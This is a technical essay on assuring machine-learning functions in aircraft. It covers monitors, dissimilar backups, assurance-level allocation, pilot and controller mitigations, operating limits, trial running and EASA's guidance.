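Boniol and colleagues tested five ACAS Xu networks and found that all five were much less accurate in states that called for a turn. The networks handled different parts of the problem, however, so the tests cannot show whether they would fail on the same input.

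In Dario and colleagues' runway study, heavy noise made the network wrong on most images and also reduced the share of errors that their out-of-model-scope monitor caught. This is a severe case because the monitor reads the network's internal values. A separately trained network would not have that link, but the noise in the image would still reach it.

Two landing networks may have more in common than two hand-written programs. Their developers might train them on the same public images, use similar network designs or follow the same rules for marking runway corners. Different random starting weights could still lead the networks to make different mistakes on some images, so a second network may be useful even if its failures are far from independent of the first's.

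Developers can measure how often two networks fail together if errors are frequent enough. Suppose each network makes 1,000 errors on the same 100,000 representative images. If the failures were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 10 images. If the developers find 400, comparing the networks can reveal at most 600 of the first network's 1,000 errors. The networks could still fail together more often in a condition missing from the test images.

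Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to rely as little as possible on machine learning by guarding it with more trustworthy systems. They acknowledge that a guard often also needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings. They suggest guarding the learned guard with simpler or different systems, ending with one that is conventionally engineered and assured.

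### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby identified a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without knowing the covariance. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. It has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

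Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it operates. Channel A, the complex one, fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is simple, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which can happen only if B is imperfect.
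2. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B either contains a fault or does not, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore doesn't make A's failure on this demand any more likely.
4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

The third step does not hold for two ordinary channels. Although the presence of a fault in B does not depend on the demand, whether B fails on a particular demand depends on how hard that demand is, and this difficulty also affects A.

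Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a doubt about one can be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in testing, for instance, the cause may be a misunderstood requirement that B shares. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates without those common faults. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of the result comes from C. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

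For a monitor on an aircraft, they use a similar formula for the rate of undetected failures:

M + F · P

F is the failure rate of the function, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the failure rate due to parts the function and monitor share, such as a sensor. If the function fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the rate of undetected failures is at most one in 10 million hours, plus M. Littlewood and Rushby argue that suitable design and assurance of the shared parts can make M small. They leave out the separate allowance C because the monitor is much simpler than the function and very different from it.

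#### Why simple monitors earn more credit

The monitor in the worked example earns no credit from this result. Engineers know that it misses some errors, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound is the model's error rate of 1 in 1,000. The same is true of any learned monitor with a measured miss rate. Such a monitor may still catch many errors, but the applicant has to justify credit for it by measuring how often it fails together with the model.

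A better candidate is a conventional monitor that removes the guidance whenever the camera and satellite positions differ by more than a fixed distance. Engineers could write that rule in a few lines of code and prove that the code follows it. If the chance of a fault were 1%, the bound would be 1 undetected error in 100,000 approaches, plus an allowance for shared causes. That is about 45 times lower than the true rate in the worked example, provided the positions always differ by more than the limit when the model is dangerously wrong.

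Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, based on proof, testing and review, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. A single failure during the final assurance tests would also undermine the claim by showing that the channel is imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later examined systems in which the simple channel is only "quasi-perfect".

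Only the monitor can cause false alarms, and no other channel reduces their number, so they need a separate claim. If false alarms would be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby ask for the monitor's probability of imperfection to be as low as 1 in 1,000,000. About 1 in 1,000 could be enough if tests also show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

#### Perfect code with the wrong requirement

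A monitor can meet its requirement and still do harm if the requirement is wrong. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The automatic reset that followed temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they needed them for the recovery.

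In 2005, the fuel system of an Airbus A340 failed to warn its crew of low fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the system used whichever appeared healthier. The one it chose could not send its commands, so two engines lost power even though other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device also produced a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded it unless both control computers had failed. The device might have provided useful protection, but the warning logic depended on the same incorrect assessment of the computers' health.

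Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the property that a monitor checks directly from the safety argument instead of the function's detailed requirements. In the A340's case, a monitor that checked whether the fuel was distributed sensibly among the tanks would have revealed the problem earlier.

For the landing system, the equivalent property is that the displayed glide path leads to the selected runway. Checking that successive runway detections have a plausible shape tests this property less directly, because a detected taxiway could pass. The comparison with satellite position tests it more directly, but its accuracy varies with the satellite signal and the runway database. A proof of the monitor's code does not cover that accuracy, so engineers have to treat it as a matter of reliability.

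### How two channels share an assurance level

Aviation standards also give credit for a second channel by letting developers reduce the assurance level of one or both. The process starts with a functional failure set, which the FAA Software & AEH Conference's *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) defines as the member or group of members whose anomalous behaviour leads to a top-level failure condition. A member that can cause a catastrophe alone needs level A, but the levels can be reduced if two sufficiently independent members would both have to go wrong to cause one.

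One such arrangement, used in runtime assurance, pairs a level A monitor with a level C function. Fenn and colleagues report that ARP4754A also allows a level A primary function with a level C backup. For machine learning, they suggest reversing these levels, with the learned primary function at level C and the conventional backup at level A.

Engineers commonly describe a second option for a catastrophic condition, in which both channels have level B. The same pattern for a hazardous condition gives level B with level D, or level C for both channels. The current edition is ARP4754B, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (SAE International, 2023), which EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, publishes as ED-79B. An applicant has to confirm the permitted combinations and their conditions there before relying on either option.

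These combinations set the rigour of development and are not derived by multiplying failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby argue that their result can provide a formal basis for such rules. It fits level A with level C best, because the level A monitor can be simple enough to be possibly perfect, while the level C function only has to be reasonably reliable. The result gives no such basis for two complex channels at level B, because their combined reliability depends on a covariance that the developers probably cannot measure.

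The initial limits in EASA's *Concept Paper* bar level A and B items, and any reduction of an item's level, from an AI/ML constituent, which removes several of these options. On a large aeroplane, the common combinations would work out as follows:

| Failure condition | Proposed channels | Result under EASA's initial limits |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Level A conventional monitor outside the constituent, level C network | Possible if EASA accepts the division |
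| Catastrophic | Level B conventional channel, level B network | Not accepted, because the network is above level C |
| Catastrophic | Two level B networks in one constituent | Not accepted, because each would need level A |
| Hazardous | Level C conventional channel outside the constituent, level C network | Possible if EASA accepts the division |
| Hazardous | Two level C networks in one constituent | Not accepted, because each would need level B |

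The ban therefore prevents an applicant from using one network to lower the assurance level of another in the same constituent. This is sensible because little is known about whether separately trained networks fail together. The ban does not rule out credit for a conventional channel outside the constituent, where the theoretical case for credit is strongest.

The limits do not clearly rule out avoiding the ban by putting two networks in separate constituents, but this separation would not change which images the networks fail on. An applicant would still have to show that the networks are independent enough, and shared training data or a shared camera would be an obvious objection.

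### The unfinished industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE invited comments from August to mid-September 2025 on a draft then titled *Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI* (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

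By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which describes the responsible working group, listed the draft under a new title, *Development and Assurance considerations for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment implemented with Machine Learning*. The target publication date was 31 December 2026. The group planned to publish supporting information and use cases by the end of June 2027, along with a study of what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

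EUROCAE's public notices do not cover how the standard will treat architectural mitigation, including whether a monitor or dissimilar channel can reduce the assurance level of a learned function. Until this is settled, an applicant can base the division between channels on ARP4754B, but has to agree on it with EASA for each project.

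## Pilots, controllers and operating limits as mitigations

An applicant who cannot count on certification credit for a second technical channel can still reduce residual risk through the pilots and controllers who use the system and through limits on its operation. These measures need little extra equipment, but they depend on assumptions about what pilots and controllers will do.

### Switching the function off

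Under SRM-02, EASA suggests that users may be able to switch off a function so that its erroneous outputs don't distract them. Switching it off protects against harm only if the user notices the error, has time to act and can do the task unaided. For example, it would not protect a pilot who believes a false glide path.

Elsewhere in the Concept Paper, EASA considers an off switch alone inadequate for some systems. If a system communicates by voice and its performance degrades, muting it is "neither sufficient nor acceptable", and the user needs another way to exchange information with it. EASA also does not require a "stop button" for every system. It prefers the broader aim of safely overriding an operation, and expects the applicant to assess the override procedure for safety and security. A pilot can turn off a landing aid at 1,000 feet with little consequence, but an automatic taxiing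 system that stopped could leave the aircraft on an active runway.

### Whether users notice errors

People monitor automation poorly when it usually works and they have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated routine checked for system faults and missed some of them. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the routine's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Participants whose only task was monitoring performed very well in both cases.

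Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students with and without an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). On events the aid missed, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

These rates come from laboratory tasks, so an applicant cannot use them in a safety assessment for trained pilots. They do show how much the result can depend on the assumed rate. If the landing system displays a false glide path on 1 approach in 10,000 and pilots notice 90% of the time, an unnoticed error occurs on 1 approach in 100,000. If they notice only a third of the time, it occurs on about 1 in 15,000.

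EASA expects users to rely too much on systems as they become more reliable, and to accept wrong outputs more often as applications move from supporting a decision (Level 1B) to cooperation and collaboration (Levels 2A and 2B). Its remedies are training and monitoring in service. If an AI-based system replaces one of two crew members, EASA wants the operator to review the procedures so that cross-checking remains at least as effective as it was between two people.

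A pilot is also not fully independent of a camera. Low sun can dazzle both, so the pilot may be least able to notice a network failure on the approaches where one is most likely. An average detection rate would then overstate the protection, as it does for two technical channels.

### Whether they have time and can manage unaided

A light aircraft approaching at 70 knots on a 3° path descends at about 1.9 metres per second, so it reaches the ground about 32 seconds after passing 200 feet. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to recognise a false glide path and 5 more to respond, the aircraft descends over 90 feet in that time. The remaining height may be enough to recover if this starts at 200 feet, but not if it starts at 100 feet.

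Response times vary widely. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Flying is different from driving, but the spread is a reason not to design for an average response. The applicant needs to know how long the slowest pilots take, including those attending to something else.

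How well pilots can do a task unaided depends on which part of it the automation has taken over. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact after long use of automation. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots need these same skills to notice that a navigation aid is wrong.

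For some functions, no amount of practice would help. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say that aviation is interested in machine learning partly because conventional engineering cannot readily solve problems such as perception in degraded visual environments. A helicopter pilot who relies on a learned function to see through dust cannot switch it off and fly by sight. Controllers may have a similar difficulty if a learned tool lets them space arriving aircraft more closely. They can stop using the tool, but the aircraft will already be close together, so they need a procedure for widening the gaps before they lose its help.

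### The assumed pilot response on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, show what can happen when a safety assessment relies on an untested pilot response. In both, a faulty sensor reading led conventional software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could stop this with two cutout switches, a form of user switch-off.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had expected pilots to respond to an unintended MCAS input. Boeing assumed they would readily recognise the input, counter it with the normal controls and follow a memorised procedure if necessary, so it classed the failure condition as major. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser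 as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings that such a failure set off in the accidents.

The Board found that the crews on the two accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight before the first accident, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that when manufacturers assess how pilots will respond to a failure, they consider all the alerts and indications it can produce. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the cutout switches to turn off the faulty function, but then reported that they could not trim the aircraft by hand.

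The lesson from MCAS applies to EASA's limit on criticality, although MCAS was not a learned system. An applicant who assumes that pilots will catch the error might class a failure condition as major instead of hazardous. On a large aeroplane, that would normally move the function from level B to level C, which is within the limit. The assumption needs testing with ordinary line pilots who have no warning of the failure and face every alarm that would accompany it.

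In its paper for the September 2026 conference, EASA similarly warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

### Operating limits

An operating limit reduces residual risk by excluding conditions where the evidence is weak. It leaves the model unchanged but narrows the claim the applicant has to support.

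An operating limit must exclude the conditions that testing missed. The landing system is already limited to daylight, but this would not help the applicant whose test images all had the sun high, because the sun can also be low during the day. Banning use of the system when the sun is low would remove those landings, 10% of the total, from the claim. If the ban were only a line in the flight manual and pilots overlooked it on 1 low-sun approach in 20, the system would still guide aircraft in untested conditions on about 0.5% of all approaches.

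The system could enforce this limit itself. Conventional software can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and aircraft's location, then disable the guidance when the aircraft is heading into a low sun. Limits on time of day, altitude or a list of approved runways are equally easy to enforce. A limit such as "no haze" is much weaker, because someone or something has to judge the haze during the approach.

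If the glide path is advisory, and the pilot may use it only alongside a direct view of the runway, fewer of the network's errors should lead to harm because the pilot has another source of information. The network still makes just as many errors, and the applicant knows no more about them. The reduction in harm disappears if pilots gradually come to rely on the display. Flight recordings could reveal this by showing whether pilots follow the display or their view of the runway when the two disagree.

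### Trial running and service experience

In a trial without authority, the function runs on real flights and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 allows "shadow operations" of this kind as a way to gather service experience. The trial adds almost no risk to the flights and exposes the function to conditions that the developers did not think to test.

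Trial running still provides limited evidence. Suppose 100 aircraft each make 500 approaches a year, and the function makes no dangerous errors. By the 3/n rule, the fleet's record would support a claim that the failure probability is below 10⁻³ per approach after about three weeks, and below 10⁻⁴ after about seven months. Supporting 10⁻⁷ would take 600 years. Trial running can therefore reveal common problems and reduce uncertainty about moderate error rates, but it cannot provide enough evidence for the most severe failure conditions.

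A trial also requires engineers to identify which outputs were wrong. For the landing system, they could compare the recorded guidance with satellite positions after each flight. The SafeOPS go-around tool suits a trial better because every approach ends in a landing or a go-around, which shows whether the prediction was right. At an airport with 500 approaches a day and 3 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, a year would provide about 550 go-arounds, enough to measure the share the tool predicts with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

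Users never see the outputs in a silent trial, so evidence about over-reliance has to come after the function enters service. In provision ORG-03, EASA asks organisations to run a continuous safety assessment based on operational data and in-service events, look for trends that may erode safety margins, and correct the problems they find. EASA notes in its roadmap that this may lead to retraining a model.

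Data on when pilots switch the guidance off would be valuable. A sudden increase in switch-offs at one airport might point to faded runway markings or a series of false alarms. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the guidance may be good or pilots may have stopped checking it. A low number of event reports is ambiguous too, because users can report only the errors they notice. An independent comparison with recorded positions is therefore still needed in service as well.

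### Licensing an AI agent

EASA mentions "licensing" an AI-based agent as a more distant possibility. The term suggests treating the agent somewhat like a pilot, who gains privileges by demonstrating competence. An agent might first run silently, then advise, and finally act under supervision, with a test before each step. EASA does not define such stages or set pass marks.

The Concept Paper cites two reports from 2019 for the idea. One comes from HARVIS, an EU project that planned to review cognitive computing in cockpits, healthcare and other fields, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The other comes from a team project in a ten-week training course for future aerospace managers. The team had 21 people from eight companies (ISAE-SUPAERO, *ECATA team project presentation April 16th*, 2019). These projects are reasonable places to explore an idea, but they are not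 a basis for approving aircraft equipment.

The US military has also considered licensing. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), from the US defence research institute IDA, assesses the benefits and challenges of licensing autonomous systems. It explains that traditional comprehensive testing becomes impractical or impossible when a system's response to the same input can change over time. This argument is weaker for the models in Issue 2, which stay frozen after approval.

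Licensing a pilot also relies on more than the test. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland study, contrasts the US Navy's engineering-based clearance of aircraft with its qualification of pilots, which rests largely on a commanding officer's trust in the pilot's decisions in unusual conditions. An examiner can draw broad conclusions from a few flights because people share a great deal of common sense and experience. A pilot who lands well at ten airports will not mistake a taxiway for a runway at the eleventh because the paint is a different shade, but a neural network might, so ten good landings by a network are much weaker evidence about the next airport.

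Staged demonstrations could still reduce risk by limiting how many people an unknown fault can harm while evidence accumulates. The statistical limits on testing would apply at every stage, and a licence would not itself add any evidence.

### The first certification projects

The learned systems closest to approval seem to be ones that warn pilots and leave them in control. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that the first applications might be runway overrun awareness and alerting systems, followed by traffic detection, over the next 12 months. An overrun system warns the crew if the aircraft is likely to run off the end of the runway. The article is undated, so those 12 months may already have passed.

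In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation reported in *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié* that a runway overrun system for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners had received European certification. The report does not establish that Embraer used machine learning, and conventional software can predict an overrun from the aircraft's speed, height and position and the length of the runway. Dubois's forecast is therefore not enough reason to count this as the first certified learned system.

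In September 2026, Ryan reported demonstrations in Cologne, where EASA has its headquarters, of AI systems for the cockpit, safety work and certification. EASA has applied its guidance to certification projects since at least 2023, but none of these reports, including Ryan's, shows that a learned system has completed certification.

### What replaces the human at Level 3

At Level 3, there may be nobody to use a cockpit switch. EASA's 2023 roadmap divided this level into 3A, where a person can override the system's decisions and actions, and 3B, where nobody can. Its example of 3B was a system that keeps a drone safe after the remote pilot loses the communication link.

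According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 includes two replacements for continuous human supervision. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human.

A remote operator can handle problems that a monitor detects, but if a network misreads a scene and no monitor detects the error, the operator receives no alert and has no reason to intervene. The monitor's detection rate therefore limits how much protection the operator can add. The operator also starts with less information than a pilot on board and has to understand the situation before acting. If one person oversees several aircraft, a condition such as fog could trigger alerts from many of them at once.

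Delegating oversight to an automated system raises the same problems as monitors and backups. The system can use conventional software to check whether a drone is inside its permitted area and has enough battery to return. But to detect a crowd at the landing site, as a person could, it would probably need a learned perception function, which would need its own assurance and might fail on the same scenes as the system it oversees.

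EASA's slides on its trustworthiness concepts link Level 3B to "unsupervised automation safety risk mitigation". They leave anything more autonomous to future work, if it proves acceptable under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. EASA's roadmap suggested that the article might need updating before more autonomous products could be allowed. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy the article as it stands. Whether a machine that emulates a human can provide human oversight is both a legal and a technical question.

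Authorities will also need to check whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. A checklist could confirm that a remote operator has a screen, a training record and an override button. Experimenters could plant errors in simulated flights, including some that trigger no alert, and measure how many the operator corrects in time.

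## Whether relying on mitigation undercuts learning assurance

Monitors, backups, pilots and operating limits can reduce the harm a learned function causes, but none of them improves the function or the evidence about it. If these mitigations can make an aircraft safe enough, an applicant might reasonably ask why it should spend years collecting images, checking labels and testing a network.

Three arguments suggest that relying on mitigation undercuts learning assurance. The first is that applicants will add safeguards instead of producing evidence about the learned component. The second is that safety should rest on conventional components, so evidence about the learned one matters little. The third is that a backup good enough to keep the aircraft safe makes the learned function unnecessary.

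### Protection as a substitute for evidence

The substitution argument is about incentives:

1. EASA lets an applicant cover some learning-assurance and explainability objectives only partly.
2. EASA accepts a monitor with a backup as the answer to the gap.
3. EASA sets no minimum coverage.
4. Protection costs less than evidence about the model.
5. Applicants will therefore provide protection and neglect the evidence.

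Relying on mitigation could undercut learning assurance even if everyone acts in good faith. The manager of a late project can set a date to install a second sensor, but nobody can promise when they will be able to explain why a network fails on certain images.

EASA accepts partial coverage because full coverage may be impractical for some applications, which is a narrower reason than cost. The weakness is that SRM-01 contains no test of impracticality. The applicant has to decide whether its coverage is sufficient, but does not have to show that it tried to do better. Another objective, DA-01, helps a little because the applicant describes its proposed learning-assurance process and takes each step into account, so the agency should notice a missing step early. Whether "too expensive" counts as "impractical" is then judged project by project.

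EASA says an applicant "may" use a monitor and backup, but it does not promise to accept every such pair. The protection also has to match the residual risk, so the less evidence there is about the network, the harder the protection is to justify. Suppose a landing function may produce a dangerous, undetected error on no more than 1 approach in 100,000. If the applicant has good evidence that the network is dangerously wrong on at most 1 approach in 1,000, the monitor may miss 1 error in 100. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 300 network errors with no misses. An applicant with no evidence about the network has to assume it could be wrong on every approach. The monitor may then miss only 1 error in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 errors with no misses.

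This applicant could instead test the network and monitor together on 300,000 approaches and look for undetected errors. But the result is valid only if the approaches represent the whole ODD and someone knows the right answer for each one. The applicant would therefore do much of the data work that learning assurance requires.

EASA sets no minimum. Neither the section on SRM nor the one on proportionality gives a percentage or a list of objectives that an applicant must always meet in full. For each assurance level, the levelling table marks an objective as one that the applicant should satisfy, should satisfy with independence, or may choose to satisfy. It has no category for objectives that mitigation may replace. The default is therefore full coverage of the applicable objectives, and an applicant has to justify using SRM to depart from it. However, nothing in the text rules out proposing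 a departure from dozens of objectives at once.

A practical minimum is to meet the learning assurance objectives that the mitigation itself depends on. A monitor cannot check the ODD unless its parameters have been defined, which is objective DA-03. Engineers cannot set a monitor's limits from data that do not match the ODD, which DM-01 addresses. They cannot predict how often the backup will take over unless they have measured the model's performance on test data, as LM-09 requires. EASA could strengthen its guidance by stating that SRM cannot replace these objectives, as it already does for the safety, security and ethics assessments.

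The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would set a much stricter standard. In comments that Halldale published, it said that "black box" systems, meaning those whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for use on board aircraft and in safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. It added that the label "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding necessary. Read strictly, this position would exclude almost any deep network. It would stop applicants from substituting mitigation for evidence, but it would also rule out designs in which the mitigation works.

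Whether protection costs less depends on the function. Comparing a network's runway position with satellite navigation is fairly cheap, but no conventional monitor is available for a network that detects people on a taxiway. The applicant must also develop the protection to the level the safety assessment requires, and operators must carry and maintain it on every aircraft.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA openly accepts substitution in one setting, AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their own work. Such a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

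EASA did not write this rule for learned functions on aircraft, but it suggests a sensible limit for them. A check can replace evidence about a model only to the extent that the check is complete and independent. The stored corrections for the ACAS X networks come close to this standard because engineers compared every grid point with a trusted table. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined on runway images missed about half of the errors, so they are far from meeting it. The danger in SRM is therefore that an applicant presents a partial check as complete.

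### Two perspectives on where trust belongs

Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion from engineering principles instead of incentives. They describe three strategies for making a system dependable:

- Fault avoidance means building the system so carefully that it contains few or no faults.
- Fault tolerance means detecting an internal error and correcting it before it causes a failure.
- Failure management means steering a failure towards a safe outcome, such as a train that stops, and then recovering from it.

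Aviation relies mainly on fault avoidance and generally reserves fault tolerance for hardware failures. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that machine learning cannot support fault avoidance, so designers should assume a learned component will fail and design the rest of the system to tolerate the failure. They call this the dependability perspective. Their methods resemble those that engineers developed, years before the current interest in AI, for using commercial software and "software of uncertain pedigree" in critical systems.

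#### Why testing needs help

Their case starts from the premise that testing alone cannot establish the failure rates aviation requires. Calculations for failure-free testing fully support this for severe failure conditions, but the argument is weaker for less severe ones. Bloomfield and Rushby associate "weak" assurance with a failure rate of about 10⁻³ and "modest" assurance with about 10⁻⁶, and relate these to the lower software levels, D and C, which EASA initially accepts for learned components on aircraft. Testing can provide much of the evidence for a claim of 10⁻³.

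It can do so only under conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves call very demanding. Testers must draw cases at random from an accurate picture of real operation and have a correct way to judge each result. For a learned function, this requires a well-defined ODD, representative data and correct labels, which are central products of learning assurance. An applicant who relied on testing alone would therefore still need them.

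#### What understanding adds

In conventional systems, engineers make up for the limits of testing by understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference to quantify how much this helps. If assessors are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, then after a test of n hours they can expect about another 10n failure-free hours, instead of the n that testing alone supports.

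This makes it feasible to approve a system in stages. Testing for 10,000 hours would support 100,000 hours of operation, which might cover a small fleet's first year, and the experience from that year would support the next. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. Koopman objects that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but consider the difference acceptable when the initial confidence is well founded, because the risk in the first year is already tolerable.

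The tenfold multiplier does not help a learned model, because its developers usually know that it makes errors and so cannot be 95% confident that it is free of faults. A conventional monitor with a few dozen lines of code can qualify for the multiplier. An hour of failure-free testing then provides stronger evidence for the monitor than for the network, which is a good reason to rest as much of the safety claim as possible on the monitor.

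#### Whether opacity rules out credit

Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand a learned component as deeply as necessary, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its inner workings. That description is fair for a deep vision network, but less so for the small collision-avoidance networks that researchers have checked exhaustively. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

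A component that cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion may still support a claim of one in a thousand. The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is that developers can provide assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, fine tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Learning assurance belongs mostly to this view. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the perspective's advocates often fail to assess realistically the potential harms, or how confident one must be that developers have eliminated them. This objection is strong against anyone who offers 99% test accuracy as proof of safety, but weaker against EASA's process, which starts from a safety assessment and limits how severe the consequences may be.

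Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that both perspectives have merit and that real designs lie on a spectrum between them, depending on how much assurance "credit" the designers claim for the learned part. Designers claim no credit for it in a purely dependability-based design and full credit in a purely trustworthiness-based one.

#### What a little credit is worth

Suppose a harmful failure may occur on at most 1 flight in 10 million. The probability of harm is the probability that the learned function needs rescuing on a flight, multiplied by the probability that the wrapper (the monitor, switch and backup) then fails. By the 3/n rule, each way of dividing the claim needs the following amounts of failure-free testing:

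| Learned function needs rescuing on at most | Flights to show this | Wrapper fails on at most | Rescues to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flight (no credit) | 0 | 1 rescue in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 flight in 100 | 300 | 1 rescue in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 rescue in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 flight in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 rescue in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 flight in 10 million (full credit) | 30 million | Every rescue | 0 |

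The first row shows the pure dependability perspective and the last shows the pure trustworthiness one. Testing alone is impractical for either. A modest claim about the network, supported by 3,000 flights, reduces the number of rescues a thousandfold compared with making no claim.

Real projects would split the work somewhat differently. Engineers can verify a conventional wrapper by proof and review as well as by testing, which moves the best division towards the first row. The errors they plant to test the wrapper must also resemble those the network will really make. If the network and the wrapper tend to fail in the same conditions, planted errors would make the wrapper look better than it is, as the joint-failure calculation for a low sun showed.

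Bloomfield and Rushby write that guarded designs can give strong assurance for the whole system with "only weak assumptions" about the learned parts. Their argument is a good reason to ask for less evidence about the network than a full claim would need, but some evidence is still necessary because even weak assumptions need support.

Adding guards also creates risks that the table leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a fire suppression system brings its own hazards, since it can fail too. They also point out that complex systems often fail because parts that each meet their requirements interact in unexpected ways, citing the 737 MAX's MCAS as one example. Each extra guard adds interactions of this kind. Beyond some point, improving the learned function may be safer than adding another guard.

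### Whether a good backup makes the network unnecessary

The redundancy argument turns the success of the protection against the function that it protects:

1. When the learned function is wrong, the backup has to keep the aircraft safe.
2. The learned function could be wrong at any time, so the backup must be able to do this wherever the function is in use.
3. A backup that can always keep the aircraft safe could do the job by itself.
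4. The learned function then adds only cost and new ways to fail, so designers should leave it out.

The demands on the backup are reasonable and match ASTM's rule on coverage.

Keeping an aircraft safe is different from doing its job, and in some designs a simple backup can provide the safety while a more capable function provides the performance. Brakes can keep a taxiing aircraft on the pavement, and the F-16's ground collision avoidance system can pull the aircraft away from a hillside, but a more capable function is still needed to reach the gate or fly the mission.

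The safety claim may also depend on the two functions together. Suppose a conventional line-following program and a steering network each lose the taxiway centreline on 1 taxi in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on 1 taxi in a million. Neither could meet a limit of one in a million alone, and removing the network would make the design's failure rate a thousand times higher. The network would improve safety less if the same conditions, such as faded paint, caused both to fail.

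An applicant can give this reply only with evidence about how often the network fails and whether it fails together with the backup. If the applicant claims no credit for the network, the backup has to meet the whole limit by itself. The redundancy argument is then much harder to answer on safety grounds, and the applicant has to justify including the network on the basis of performance or cost.

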